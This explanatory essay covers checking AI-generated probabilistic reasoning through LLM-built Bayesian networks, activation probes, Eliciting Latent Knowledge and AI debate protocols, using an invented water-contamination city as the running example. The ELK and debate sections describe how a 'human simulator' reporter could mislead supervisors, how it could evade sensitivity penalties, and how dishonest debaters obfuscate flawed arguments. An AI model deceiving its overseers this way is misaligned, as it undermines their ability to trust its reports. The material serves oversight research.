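P = (p1 × ... × pn) / [p1 × ... × pn + (1 − p1) × ... × (1 − pn)]

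This is the same as adding log-odds, starting from even odds. The method has the familiar weakness of counting related factors as separate evidence, so ten factors at 0.75 each give odds of 59,049 to 1 even if they overlap. Even so, Feng and colleagues report that its probabilities agreed with human judgements on 30% more cases than probabilities taken directly from language models.

A successor, *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is meant to handle the dependence by having the language model group related factors under hidden causes, much as the city could add a node for each cabinet. Ordinary software then applies variable elimination to this network and averages the result with that of a network without the hidden causes. In the test, each system had to decide whether one of two facts supported an outcome more strongly or both supported it equally. On a score from 0 to 1 where guessing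 earns 0.333, ANCHOR got 0.606, BIRD 0.526 and the language model alone 0.470. Leaving out the network with hidden causes lowered ANCHOR's score by 0.09 with a larger language model, but by only 0.014 with a smaller one.

These scores measure comparisons between facts, so they don't show whether facts given a probability of 0.9 are true 90% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also warn that the language model's biases or invented structures can carry over into the network, and they recommend human oversight and regular audits.

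With such methods, the reviewer knows that the network produced the final probability, but not why the language model chose those factors or whether it matched them correctly to the case. A removal test can check the matching. If the reviewer deletes the only sentence about a power cut and the model still selects "power cut" as a factor, something else in the description or in the model's training must have caused that choice.

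### Looking for the posterior inside the model

Researchers can also look for a posterior in a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. Someone who knows its probabilities but sees only the symbols can calculate a posterior over the hidden states.

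With three hidden states, each posterior is a point in a triangle. In one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the possible points form a fractal. They fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts the posterior from the transformer's activations, and its predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The transformers had been trained only to predict symbols and had not been given the posteriors.

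Those transformers had trained on the same processes used in the test. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models do the same for a process that first appears in their input. They gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. At the best layers, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the posteriors. When the researchers shuffled the posteriors so that they no longer matched the activations, the probes explained almost none.

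High percentages can mislead because a probe can use thousands of activations. Sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one also gave surprisingly high values. The model might also be storing only the probabilities of the next letter, from which a probe could sometimes reconstruct the posterior. In one of the four families of processes, a linear probe can't distinguish a model that stores the posterior from one that stores only next-letter probabilities. In two others, the activations contained information about the posterior that next-letter probabilities couldn't explain, and in the fourth the result varied.

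Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations to encode a different posterior over the last few letters. The model's predictions moved towards those the new posterior implied, while inserting a random posterior had no such effect. This test is much like the removal test, except that it changes the belief instead of the evidence. They acknowledge that the next-letter part of the posterior could explain the effect.

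An activation can also contain a belief that the model barely uses. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user and then saw which one the user preferred. The version trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program agreed with that program in 84% of cases, while the version trained on the users' true choices agreed with it in 69%. Guessing would give 33%.

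Probes found beliefs about the users' preferences in both versions. The researchers then inserted a new belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The first version scored 0.77 and the second 0.52, about chance level. Even in the first version, the upper layers still contained a readable belief, but changing it there didn't affect the recommendation. A successful probe alone therefore can't establish that a written network is faithful.

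These experiments are still far from the city's problem. The biggest model in the study by Balcells and colleagues has 9 billion parameters, and the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well. More fundamentally, a probe has to be trained on correct posteriors, so someone must know the true process. In the city, a researcher could train a probe to find the posterior of the network that the model wrote down. But that posterior would often rise and fall with the posterior of a network with cabinets, so the probe might succeed whichever network the model used.

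### Eliciting latent knowledge

A harder problem arises if the AI system has information that its supervisors can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in the vault. If the predictor forecasts the faked picture because it has inferred the tampering, its internal state must reflect that inference. The supervisors want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to tell them what the predictor has inferred.

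Christiano and colleagues model the predictor and the humans as reasoning with Bayesian networks that have different nodes. The predictor might have a node for what is at every point in space, while the humans have one node for where the diamond is. They want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which works out the values of the human nodes from those of the predictor's nodes. Training might instead produce a "human simulator", which calculates what a human would conclude from the video and the actions alone.

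The supervisors train the reporter on cases that humans can judge confidently. If all the human judgements are right, the translator and the simulator give the same answers on these cases, so training doesn't favour the translator. If some are wrong, the simulator has a lower training error because it reproduces the mistakes.

Suppose that a faulty software update set off many of the 190 alarms in the invented city, and that the AI system's predictor has inferred this from their timing. The utility's staff would conclude from the alarms that the water is contaminated. A direct translator would report the update, while a human simulator would report contamination and could support that claim with a network the staff would find entirely convincing.

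If the simulator produced both the network and the answers, the removal test wouldn't expose it, because reversing an alarm would change the simulator's answer by exactly as much as the staff would expect. The reviewer would have to compare the network with something that depends on the predictor itself, such as its forecast of tomorrow's readings. If the predictor forecasts that the alarms will stop as soon as someone reinstalls the old software, that contradicts the report of contamination.

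Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding more sensors and more careful supervisors to reduce human mistakes and make tampering harder. They also think this may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They accept the objection that no real AI system reasons with one tidy Bayesian network, but answer that a training method meant to work in every case shouldn't fail in such a simple one, and that a messier system would probably be no easier to make honest. This is a fair defence of the example as a counterexample, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce a human simulator in practice. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalize honestly.

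Other replies try to make training more likely to produce the translator. A penalty for complexity might help, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's network grows, so for a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a human would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without conveying what the predictor had inferred.

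Probes can read the predictor without relying on its answers. In the flight experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded beliefs from the model version trained on true choices and calculated the best recommendations from them. These recommendations matched the Bayesian program's in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the model's own, so the activations contained useful information missing from its answers. But the researchers could train their probes on exact posteriors. If the only labels are human judgements, a probe has the same ambiguity as the reporter, because it can fit those labels by finding either what is true or what a human would believe.

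## Checking a sample of the argument

Once someone has written out an argument as a list of claims, a reviewer can check only a random few. Whether that is enough depends on how many claims would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statistical assumption that we would accept if most of the published papers on it were sound and supported it. Suppose somebody claims that two thirds of the papers are sound and support it. If the conclusion that most do is false, then at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those claimed as support, have been wrongly counted. Checking one paper drawn at random from those claimed as support therefore exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4, and checking 11 exposes it with probability above 95%. These probabilities are the same whether the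 field has 99 papers or 9,900.

Now suppose the claim is that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper would overturn the majority, so the reviewer has to check all 50.

### A random sample of the alarms

In the invented city, 190 of the 300 sensors alarmed, and it takes at least 183 alarms to bring the posterior above one half and close the supply. An alarm is misread if the record shows it but a working sensor would have stayed silent. Correcting eight misread alarms would lower the posterior to 0.49 and overturn the decision. Misread silences don't matter here, because correcting them would only add alarms.

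If at least eight alarms are misread, each random draw from the 190 finds one with probability at least 8/190, or about 4%. The probability that n draws with replacement all miss is at most

(1 − 8/190)^n

which falls to 5% at about 70 draws. A reviewer who never draws the same alarm twice needs only 59. At two minutes each, that takes about two hours, compared with ten hours for all 300 readings.

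If 220 sensors had alarmed, it would take 38 misread alarms to overturn the decision, and the reviewer could check about 16 alarms at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. With 183 alarms, one misread alarm would overturn the decision, and the reviewer would have to check 174 for the same chance of finding it.

This calculation holds even if the errors aren't random, and even if a saboteur chose which alarms to fake, as long as the saboteur couldn't predict which ones the reviewer would draw. It no longer applies if the reviewer always starts at the top of the list, because a saboteur could predict that.

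If all 70 draws turn out to be sound, the 95% is the chance that the sample would have caught an error if enough alarms were misread to change the decision, not the chance that the decision is right. One misread alarm doesn't show that the decision is wrong, since the city can tolerate seven. Even if only two of the 190 were misread, 70 draws would find at least one of them about half the time. A reviewer who rejected the decision at the first error would often reject a sound decision, so it makes more sense to check more alarms.

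### Which claims to sample

The reviewer can draw the alarms with equal probability because they all count equally. When some claims in an argument matter more than others, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory.

A sensitive block is a set of claims that would change the conclusion if we reversed the answers to all of them. We give every claim i a weight t_i, which can't be negative, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

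ρ = minimum of t_1 + ... + t_n, such that the sum of t_i over B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B

This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve. The reviewer uses its solution to sample the claims, drawing claim i with probability t_i/ρ. If the conclusion is wrong, the wrong answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so a single draw picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

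In the city, every sensitive block contains at least eight alarms. The best solution gives each alarm a weight of 1/8 and each silence a weight of 0, so ρ is 190/8, or 23.75. In the example of the papers, ρ is 4 when the claimed share is 2/3 and 50 when the claimed share is 50/99.

In a smaller invented argument with unequal evidence, one laboratory test and four sensors all indicate contamination. Reversing the test would lower the log-odds by 2, reversing a sensor would lower them by 1, and the decision changes if they fall by 3 or more. The smallest sensitive blocks are the test with any one sensor, and any three sensors. The linear program gives the test a weight of 2/3 and each sensor a weight of 1/3, for a total of 2. The reviewer should therefore draw the test with probability 1/3 and each sensor with probability 1/6. If the decision is wrong, one draw finds an error with probability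 at least 1/2. Drawing each of the five with equal probability would guarantee a probability of only 2/5.

A simple rule comes close to the best solution for any sum of log-odds. The reviewer draws each observation with probability proportional to how far reversing it would lower the log-odds. As long as no single reversal would lower the log-odds by the whole margin, one draw finds an error with probability at least the margin divided by the total of these reductions over all observations. In the city, that is 3.19/77, or about 1 in 24.

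Sampling works worst for an argument that depends on every claim, such as a mathematical proof. Each claim is a sensitive block by itself, so every weight is 1 and ρ is the number of claims. If a proof has 300 steps and one is wrong, the reviewer has to check 285 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

### Debate between two AI systems

So far, the reviewer could settle each claim by looking at one sensor or reading one paper. In a longer argument, a claim may need its own supporting argument, whose claims need support in turn, and nobody can write out the whole tree. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judging such arguments through a debate between two AI systems, with a human as judge. One system gives an answer and divides its argument into claims, the other challenges a claim, and the first defends it with simpler claims. This continues until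 they reach a claim the judge can settle directly. The researchers hoped that training AI systems to win such debates would teach them to answer honestly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2026) describes a debate between two AI systems about a large change to a computer program. One system wrote the code and defends it, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

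The 2018 proposal included a theorem that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little computing power can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It includes every problem in NP and is probably much larger. But the theorem assumes that the honest debater can always work out which of the opponent's claims is false.

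### Flaws that neither side can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 20 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess which claim to challenge, and will probably pick a true one.

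Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in their 2020 report, *Debate update*. They didn't think the example with primes would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They were more worried by what happened when people debated ordinary physics questions.

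In these experiments, human debaters argued about problems such as the behaviour of icebergs or of a train on a circular track. The judges were paid online workers. Many early judgements were poor, so Barnes and Christiano began to screen the workers for attention and critical reasoning. They also accepted only workers who got at least one easier physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would still be too hard for them.

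Debaters used several dishonest tactics, and the researchers changed the rules to deal with most of them. Some debaters were evasive, so the researchers introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. Others made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later, so the researchers added cross-examination. An AI debater's opponent could question a copy of it saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the debate continued. For human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

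No rule solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, for any of their physics questions a debater could construct a false argument that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. Every step in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. The honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and to favour the honest side the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step.

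The report gives no success rates, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that the problem arises in ordinary arguments between people, but not how common it is. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search can do this if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough that the conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. The city's argument about 190 alarms is robust in this sense, unlike a 300-step proof. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

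### Writing out every human-readable step

The researchers who designed doubly-efficient debate describe it in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024. The procedure avoids obfuscation by requiring the whole argument in advance:

1. The first AI system writes out every step. Where a step needs human judgement, it predicts what a person would decide.
2. The second points to one step that it considers wrong.
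3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

In the post's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. They plan to collect the existing studies, exclude those with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding which flaws are "clear" takes human judgement, possibly hundreds of times. In a debate, a person only has to judge the study that the second AI system points to. If people would disagree about it, the first AI system states a probability and the judge asks several people, so the number of questions stays fixed however many studies there are.

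The honest AI system needs only slightly more computing time than it would take to carry out the plan directly, even if its opponent uses far more. "Doubly efficient" refers to this saving in computing time and the saving in human judgement. This works only if the argument is short enough to write out in steps that a person can judge.

This may be impossible for an AI system that has learned shortcuts from a huge amount of data. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but each step would take 1,000 more to explain to a person, so a full explanation has a million steps. Obfuscation becomes possible again if the second AI system picks one of the 1,000 short steps and the first explains only that one, because the first system can include a false step that neither system can locate. This shorter procedure would take about 2,000 steps in total.

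The post discusses letting the second AI system secretly plant solutions in related problems, then test whether the first can solve them. If the first can't, it presumably couldn't have checked its own claims either. This test works for some kinds of problem but not others.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the second debater has to do. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system is the prover and the other is the estimator, which never has to find the false claim:

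1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how probable the different combinations of true and false subclaims are.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and commits to whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until a person judges the last one.

In the example with primes, the estimator can assign each of the 20 ranges a 1 in 20 chance of containing a factor. The range the prover picks will most likely contain no factor, so the estimator is off by only 0.05. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/400. The prover's reward depends on the size of these errors, so it gets almost no reward for obfuscating.

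The scoring also stops the estimator from doubting everything. In each round, the scoring compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by the new subclaims. If the two differ in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so when a dishonest estimator finally contradicts itself or the human judge, the prover gains more than it lost earlier.

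An honest prover can still lose with a correct argument if the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims. The estimator could then shift each probability by an amount too small to punish and still change the result. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

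however the errors depend on one another. This is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ. In the city, if each reading has a 1% chance of being misread, the probability that the decision changes is at most 23.75%, even in the worst case where eight alarms always go wrong together.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability, as above. It proves that an honest prover can succeed if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim. It also proves that, against any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. Unstable arguments therefore fail whether they are true or false. This is the safer way to fail, but it prevents some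 true conclusions from winning.

These guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The amount of computation the estimator needs also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 32,768 with five subclaims but would be about 10^271 with 300, so an argument based on 300 readings would need several layers of small groups.

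### Rejecting delicate arguments

The protocol from Li and colleagues handles the same class of stable arguments, but its guarantee applies to every question. The first debater divides the claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. The second debater calculates ρ. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using the probabilities from the linear program, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

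If the original claim is false, each level preserves an error with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate with d levels exposes the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims and there are three levels, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it.

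The second debater only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator has to adapt its strategy to the prover. Li and colleagues think this makes their version easier to train.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions, because the number of questions needed for the same argument must grow in proportion to ρ^d. A better debate format therefore can't make it practical to check an argument that depends sensitively on hundreds of human judgements, unless the format uses additional knowledge of how people make them.

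### Proofs from a single AI system

Debate also requires two AI systems that are about equally capable, with at least one of them arguing for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and show that one untrusted system can be enough if the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers it uses never changes its output.

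In the simplest version, the AI system first commits to the full list of questions and answers by sending a short digital fingerprint of it. It then proves that this list leads to the claimed result. After that, the reviewer chooses random entries, asks to see them, and checks those answers with a person. The fingerprint prevents the AI system from changing an entry once it knows which ones the reviewer has chosen. The number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong answers the computation can tolerate. If ε is 2%, about 150 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error when more than 2% of the answers are wrong, whether there are 10,000 answers or a million.

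This version is secure only against an AI system with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also have a version that is secure against an unlimited system, but the reviewer has to exchange more messages with the system and do more work. They also treat the case where the answers follow a simple polynomial, in which one random check is enough for much the same reason as in the polynomial proofs of exact inference.

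Robustness has to hold for every input, and the city's rule fails that condition because on a morning with 183 alarms, a single reading decides the outcome. Li and colleagues require stability only for the answers claimed, which suits the city better. Chen and colleagues suggest making a fragile computation robust by rewording a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Like a second reviewer, these methods help with careless mistakes but not with a false belief that everyone shares.

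### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They measure this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right answer. For a calculation that a circuit of s elementary logic gates can perform, they prove that it is at most

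log2(s) + 3

The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log2(s) bits, and three more bits for its two inputs and its output. A circuit with 4,096 gates is more than enough to count the city's alarms and compare the total with 183, so the judge would read at most 15 bits. For a circuit with a million gates, the limit is about 23 bits.

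Any rule that depends on all 300 readings needs at least nine bits, so nobody could reduce this to two or three. Letting the judge choose bits at random reduces that number by at most a few.

For a small circuit, an ordinary program can find the faulty gate by recalculating each one. For the larger problems the paper also covers, the debaters need unlimited computing power, so an obfuscated argument can't arise. The judge reads the input directly, and the proof assumes that the input is correct. In the city, such a debate could confirm that the record contains at least 183 alarms, but not that the sensors were working.

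### Theorems and experiments

The guarantees in these papers are mathematical results about the best strategies for ideal debaters. They don't show that training a language model would lead it to use those strategies. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists testing with language models as an open problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave it open for prover-estimator debate. They recommend training the estimator several times for each change to the prover, because their theorem assumes an estimator that has adapted to the current prover.

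Other researchers tested simpler forms of debate in 2023 and 2024. Li and colleagues cite these experiments as some evidence that debate helps certain limited language models judge other models' answers more accurately. Those models were far less capable than today's, and the experiments predate prover-estimator debate, so they couldn't test its main idea. Li and colleagues also mention a debate-like method used to train a mathematics model, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Its use shows that developers find such methods useful, but mathematics is an easier test than a question about contaminated water, because people can usually agree whether a step in a proof is valid.

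### Errors that no sample of readings can find

Random sampling finds errors in individual readings but not errors shared across them. If the sensors in each cabinet had a correlation of 0.1, or the false-alarm rate were 0.54, the city should leave the supply open, but the reviewer could check all 190 alarms and find no errors.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Li and colleagues assume that the rule for combining the answers gives the right conclusion whenever all the answers are right. In the city, the rule is "close the supply if at least 183 sensors alarmed", and that threshold depends on an assumed false-alarm rate and on the assumption of independence. If either assumption is wrong, the rule can fail even with perfect readings.

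The assumptions must therefore be separate claims. The city's argument might then have 302 claims: the 300 readings, a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.522, and a claim that the correlation within cabinets is below 0.05. Each limit is roughly the value at which that error alone would change the decision. Each assumption is a sensitive block by itself, so the linear program gives it a weight of 1, eight times the weight of an alarm. The total, ρ, rises only from 23.75 to 25.75. In practice, a reviewer should check both assumptions directly and sample only the alarms.

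This argument still has a gap, because both claims are true if the false-alarm rate is 0.51 and the correlation is 0.03, yet the posterior is then only about 0.46. The claims share one margin, and each allows an error that could use up all of it, so the limits have to be stricter. If the false-alarm rate is at most 0.505 and the correlation is at most 0.01, the posterior is at least 0.84, provided the readings are right. Even these limits allow errors that use up part of the margin, so five misread alarms instead of eight could overturn the decision, and the reviewer needs about 113 draws instead of 70.

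The claim about the false-alarm rate also needs evidence, which the reviewer can sample in the same way. A month of clean mornings gives 9,000 readings. If half of them are recorded as alarms, the true rate could reach 0.522 only if nearly 200 of the 4,500 recorded silences were wrong, and about 70 random checks would probably find at least one of those errors. If the recorded rate were 0.52, about 16 wrong silences would be enough, and the reviewer would need about 800 checks.

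An argument that depends on the difference between 0.52 and 0.522 would fail any reasonable limit on ρ, and it should, because a month of records couldn't establish such a small difference even if every entry were correct. The stricter limit of 0.505 is difficult for the same reason. If the true rate is 0.50, the city would need more than five months of clean mornings to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.505.

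## Deciding how much to check before a deadline

In a real emergency, people would be drinking the water while the reviewer checked the posterior. Further checking is worthwhile only while

chance of reversing a wrong decision × loss avoided > cost of the delay

Dagum and Chavez describe a similar rule for urgent medical decisions. A program should keep computing if the expected value of more computation exceeds the harm from waiting, and otherwise recommend a treatment immediately.

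### What a minute of checking costs

Suppose a needless shut-off does the invented city 1 unit of harm, and missed contamination does 20 units, spread evenly over 10 hours. If contamination has probability p, closing the supply has an expected harm of 1 − p and leaving it open has an expected harm of 20p. These are equal at p = 1/21, or about 0.05, so the city should close the supply above that probability instead of the one half used so far. The city then needs 175 alarms to close the supply instead of 183, and this morning's margin grows from 3.19 to 6.19.

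If the supply stays open during a check, each hour of delay adds 0.96 × 2, or about 1.9 units, to the expected loss. A check with a 10% chance of averting a needless shut-off reduces the expected loss by 0.1 units, so it has to finish in about three minutes to be worthwhile. Reading every observation would take one reviewer 10 hours, and by then contaminated water would have done all its harm. Finishing that work in three minutes would take 200 reviewers.

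Even three minutes is too long if the 0.96 is right. There is then only a 4% chance that the water is clean, so a perfect check is worth 0.04 units and justifies a delay of 75 seconds. A reviewer who gives a check a 10% chance of averting a needless shut-off must already think the posterior is probably too high. The check could also wrongly persuade the city to leave contaminated water flowing. If the chance of that is 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 units, which cancels the whole benefit.

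The city can avoid most of this loss by closing the supply first and checking afterwards. Suppose the loss from a needless shut-off also builds up evenly over 10 hours. Checking for an hour with the supply closed then adds at most 0.1 units of loss, and a reviewer who finds a mistake after that hour still prevents the other 0.9. The reviewer prevents less if most of the loss comes from the closure itself, for example because engineers have to flush the pipes before reopening.

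If the posterior is 0.03, the city leaves the supply open anyway, so checking delays no action and the reviewer has more time. But the check loses value as the harm builds up. A perfect check that takes two hours can still prevent 16 of the 20 units of harm, so it is worth 0.03 × 16, or 0.48 units, while one that takes 10 hours is worth nothing.

### Two errors that matter only together

With the old threshold of one half, either a correlation of 0.1 within cabinets or a false-alarm rate of 0.54 would have been enough to keep the supply open. With the new threshold, neither changes the decision alone, but both together do:

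| Assumptions | Posterior with 190 alarms | Alarms needed to close the supply |
|---|---|---|
| As the builders set them | 0.96 | 175 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within cabinets | 0.17 | 184 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.54 | 0.09 | 188 |
| Both | 0.01 | 202 |

A reviewer who tested each assumption separately would find that the decision survives both tests and might wrongly conclude that it is safe. Adding the two effects would overstate the combined drop. The correlation alone lowers the log-odds by 4.8 and the false-alarm rate alone by 5.4, but together they lower them by 7.6. A false-alarm rate of 0.54 weakens the evidence, so dividing that evidence by the design effect of 1.9 removes less.

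Suspecting both errors isn't enough reason to leave the supply open. Suppose that, after seeing this morning's readings, the reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that both errors are present and a 10% chance that the network is right. The probability of contamination is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.11, which is still above the threshold. The reviewer would have to be about 96% sure of both errors before leaving the supply open. No reviewer can become that sure in three minutes, so someone has to measure the correlation and the false-alarm rate beforehand.

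### What to check beforehand and what to check live

The utility can check the network's structure, probabilities and software months in advance, because they don't depend on this morning's readings. A delay then would use up only staff time. The utility can also calculate the table above for every plausible combination of errors. Four doubtful assumptions, each either as built or at its worst plausible value, give 16 combinations, which a computer can work through in seconds.

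The new readings, their sources, and the margin can't be checked until the morning itself. Someone also has to confirm that the earlier review still applies. Similarly, astronomers train a network before a gravitational wave arrives and check its posterior afterwards.

The reviewer should start with the checks that have the highest expected benefit per minute. In the city, a sensible order is as follows.

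With a few minutes:

1. Confirm that the network, its tables and the sensors' software are the versions that somebody reviewed.
2. Check that the readings are fresh and come from 300 different devices, and ask whether anyone changed anything overnight.
3. Look for alarms concentrated in a few cabinets or among recently updated sensors.
4. Compare the number of alarms with the table, and with a simple second estimate.
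5. Decide whether to close the supply.

With a few hours:

6. Test the water itself.
7. Trace about 34 randomly chosen alarms to their sensors. This is half the earlier sample, because 16 alarms would now have to be wrong to change the decision.
8. If the program only approximates the posterior, run a slower method or posterior SBC.

With several days:

9. Estimate the false-alarm rate and the correlations again from recent clean mornings, and update the table.
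10. Give the network planted cases, and score its past probabilities against what happened.

Testing the water comes first among the slower checks because one good test can provide as much evidence as many sensors. Suppose a laboratory test detects 95% of contamination and gives a false positive for 1% of clean samples. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95, which is about as much evidence as 25 alarms. A negative result would lower the posterior from 0.96 to 0.55, which is still too high to reopen the supply. A second independent negative would lower it to 0.06, and the city would still need a third before reopening.

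### A deliberately simple second estimate

The second estimate in step 4 should use as few of the network's assumptions as possible. The utility could keep a list of how many sensors alarmed on each clean morning in the past year. If the network is right, fewer than one clean morning in 100,000 has 190 alarms or more. If the false-alarm rate is 0.54 and the correlation within cabinets is 0.1, about four clean mornings a year have that many.

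Finding four such mornings on the list would therefore be strong evidence against the 0.96. If contamination occurs on one morning in 1,000, finding four would suggest a posterior of about 0.02. Finding none would be reassuring, since the chance of that would be only 2% if both errors were present. The reviewer can count these mornings in seconds, and the count reflects the real false-alarm rate and correlations even if nobody has estimated them.

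Safety engineers call two separate lines of evidence for one claim a two-legged argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, mention one approach with a complex first leg and a deliberately simple second one. They used a small Bayesian network to calculate how much a second leg helps. The claim was that a safety system fails less than once per 1,000 times it is needed. One leg was 4,602 tests without a failure, which is misleading if the "oracle" that judges the results is faulty. The other was a proof that the software meets its specification, which is misleading if the specification is wrong.

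In one example, the probability that the claim was false was 0.12 with either leg alone and 0.045 with both. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two probabilities, as if the legs were independent, would have given 0.014.

The example is also favourable, because it gives a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, whereas independent errors would coincide 17.5% of the time. By Littlewood and Wright's formula, independent errors would leave a doubt of about 0.07. If both were wrong 25% of the time, the doubt would be about 0.09, and the second leg would hardly have been worth the effort.

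Littlewood and Wright also found that good news can reduce confidence. In an extreme example, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered the probability that the system was safe enough from 0.996 to 0.668, because such a long run made it more likely that the oracle was missing failures. They take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

In the city, both estimates rely on the same sensors and assume they behave as they did last year. If a faulty update went out last night, the network would give 0.96 and the list would show no clean morning with so many alarms. The estimates would agree, but both would be wrong, so the reviewer should ask about overnight changes before comparing the estimates.

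If the estimates disagree and there is no time to find out why, the reviewer should decide by comparing how bad each possible mistake would be. A reviewer who gives equal weight to 0.96 and 0.02 gets 0.49, and should close the supply because wrongly leaving it open would be worse than wrongly closing it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the Iraq war, American crews had to make this kind of decision with Patriot, a radar-guided system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, one crew destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew had about one minute to decide.

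Many of the contributing factors existed before that minute. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded one set of codes for identifying friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it automatically, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about.

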